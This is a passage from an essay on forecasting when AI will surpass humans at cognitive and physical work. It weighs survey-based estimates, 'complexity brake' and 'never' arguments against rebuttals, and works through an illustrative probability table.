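This gives 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%, so Hanson concluded that human-level AI was two to four centuries away. His method has an advantage over asking for a date, because researchers know more about what they have seen than about the future. But he had spoken to only a few people, and his estimate holds only if progress stays steady.

The rate of progress did not stay steady. Neural networks won the image-recognition competition in 2012, and much of AI changed within a decade. At the old rate, a subfield that had covered 10% of the distance by 2012 would have reached only 17% by 2026, which is hard to believe of translation or programming. When AI Impacts asked researchers a version of Hanson's question in 2023, their answers implied a date of 2042, more than a century earlier than the same method had given eleven years before.

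Hanson's figures may still be more realistic for some physical skills. A roboticist who thinks robot hands have covered 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years would estimate another 180 years using the same formula. But one breakthrough could make that estimate as outdated as those for language.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of how the mind works. They also described a "complexity brake", in which progress slows as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, because they find more special cases and need more elaborate theories. They expected that people at the end of this century would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

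They were right that understanding the brain is slow work, as the difficulty of simulating even a roundworm shows, but they wrongly assumed that AI had to wait for that understanding. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text without a theory of how people understand language, and often without knowing how the finished model works. This approach avoided the complexity brake for writing and programming. It has done less for robots so far, partly because there is no comparable supply of data to train them on.

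Research can also get harder for reasons unrelated to the brain. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is only about 15% more researchers for each successive doubling. If AI research became harder at the same rate, k in the simple model above would be about 1.15, well below the value of 2 at which progress starts to slow. The chip industry kept up for fifty years by hiring more people. AIs doing research could supply far more labour than that, but they would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments.

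### Never: complex systems and intractable problems

Moravec's case that machines can think assumes that the mind arises entirely from physical law and that a computer can simulate physical law. He considered both assumptions well supported. The most developed recent arguments that machines will never surpass humans share the first assumption but challenge what follows from the second.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no computer can have general intelligence. They describe the brain as a complex system, whose parts and rules keep changing as it interacts with its surroundings. The weather is a simpler example. Mathematical models can approximate such systems briefly or in part, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that no model can predict their behaviour well enough to reproduce it. They conclude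 that machines will remain limited to narrow and regular tasks, because computers can only execute mathematical models.

A critic can accept all their claims about complex systems and still reject the conclusion. To surpass people, a machine has to do tasks well, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular brain would do next. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, without a model of any human brain. Similarly, an engineer can design a roof that survives next month's storms even though nobody can predict them hour by hour.

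Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would never manage open-ended conversation, a claim that now looks doubtful. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both a person and a language model, then decide which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is too short to settle the matter, but the model did much better than the argument would lead anyone to expect.

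The argument is more persuasive as a warning about reliability. A model trained on past examples can fail when the world changes in ways the examples did not cover, and a robot in a crowded home will encounter many such changes. This is a reason to expect rare and dangerous mistakes, and so perhaps a long delay before machines surpass humans. But people also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so the argument doesn't show that machines will always make more.

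In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she wants and use any learning method. She only has to produce a program that imitates people slightly better than chance. They prove that a method guaranteed to find such a program in a reasonable time could also solve an NP-hard problem, a kind for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists. They conclude that nobody can build human-like AI this way in practice, even under ideal conditions.

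The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof requires the method to work for every possible pattern of behaviour, while real human behaviour is highly structured. Similarly, no compression program can shrink every possible file, because most possible files are random, but a program can easily shrink ordinary English text. To make the proof apply to people, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, which suggests that writing, at least, is not one of them.

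The proof also concerns imitation, but a machine could design better drugs or fold shirts faster than anyone without behaving like a person. Walsh's argument from computational complexity has a similar weakness, because complexity limits people as much as machines.

Neither argument gives a separate reason why physical work should be impossible for machines. Robots fail at it for practical reasons, such as slippery glasses and missing data, and engineers have made measurable progress on these.

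### How physical work changes the date

A calculation with illustrative probabilities shows how much including physical work can change a forecast. Suppose machines surpass people at cognitive work in 2030 with a probability of 20%, in 2035 with 30%, in 2045 with 25% and in 2060 with 15%, leaving 10% for much later or never. Suppose also that, whatever the date for cognitive work, machines surpass people at physical work 5 years later with a probability of 40%, 15 years later with 40%, or 30 years later with 20%.

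To find the chance that machines have surpassed people at both by 2050, add up the combinations that arrive in time. If cognitive work falls in 2030 or 2035, a delay of 5 or 15 years is short enough. If it falls in 2045, only a delay of 5 years is:

(20% × 80%) + (30% × 80%) + (25% × 40%) = 50%

| By the end of | Cognitive work only | Cognitive and physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 0% |
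| 2035 | 50% | 8% |
| 2040 | 50% | 20% |
| 2045 | 75% | 28% |
| 2050 | 75% | 50% |
| 2060 | 90% | 64% |
| 2090 | 90% | 90% |

Adding physical work moves the date by which the chance reaches 50% from 2035 to 2050. The chances for the earliest dates change most, with the chance by 2035 falling from 50% to 8%. The table covers only what machines can do, and building enough robots to replace most manual workers would take longer.

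It is probably wrong to assume that the delay is the same no matter when AI surpasses people at cognitive work. An AI that did so in 2030 or 2035 might design better robots and cut the delay to 5 years. If it did, and the later cases stayed the same, the 50% date would be 2040. But AI that arrived so early would have less data about touch and fewer robots to work with. If that stretched the delay to 30 years, the 50% date would be 2065.
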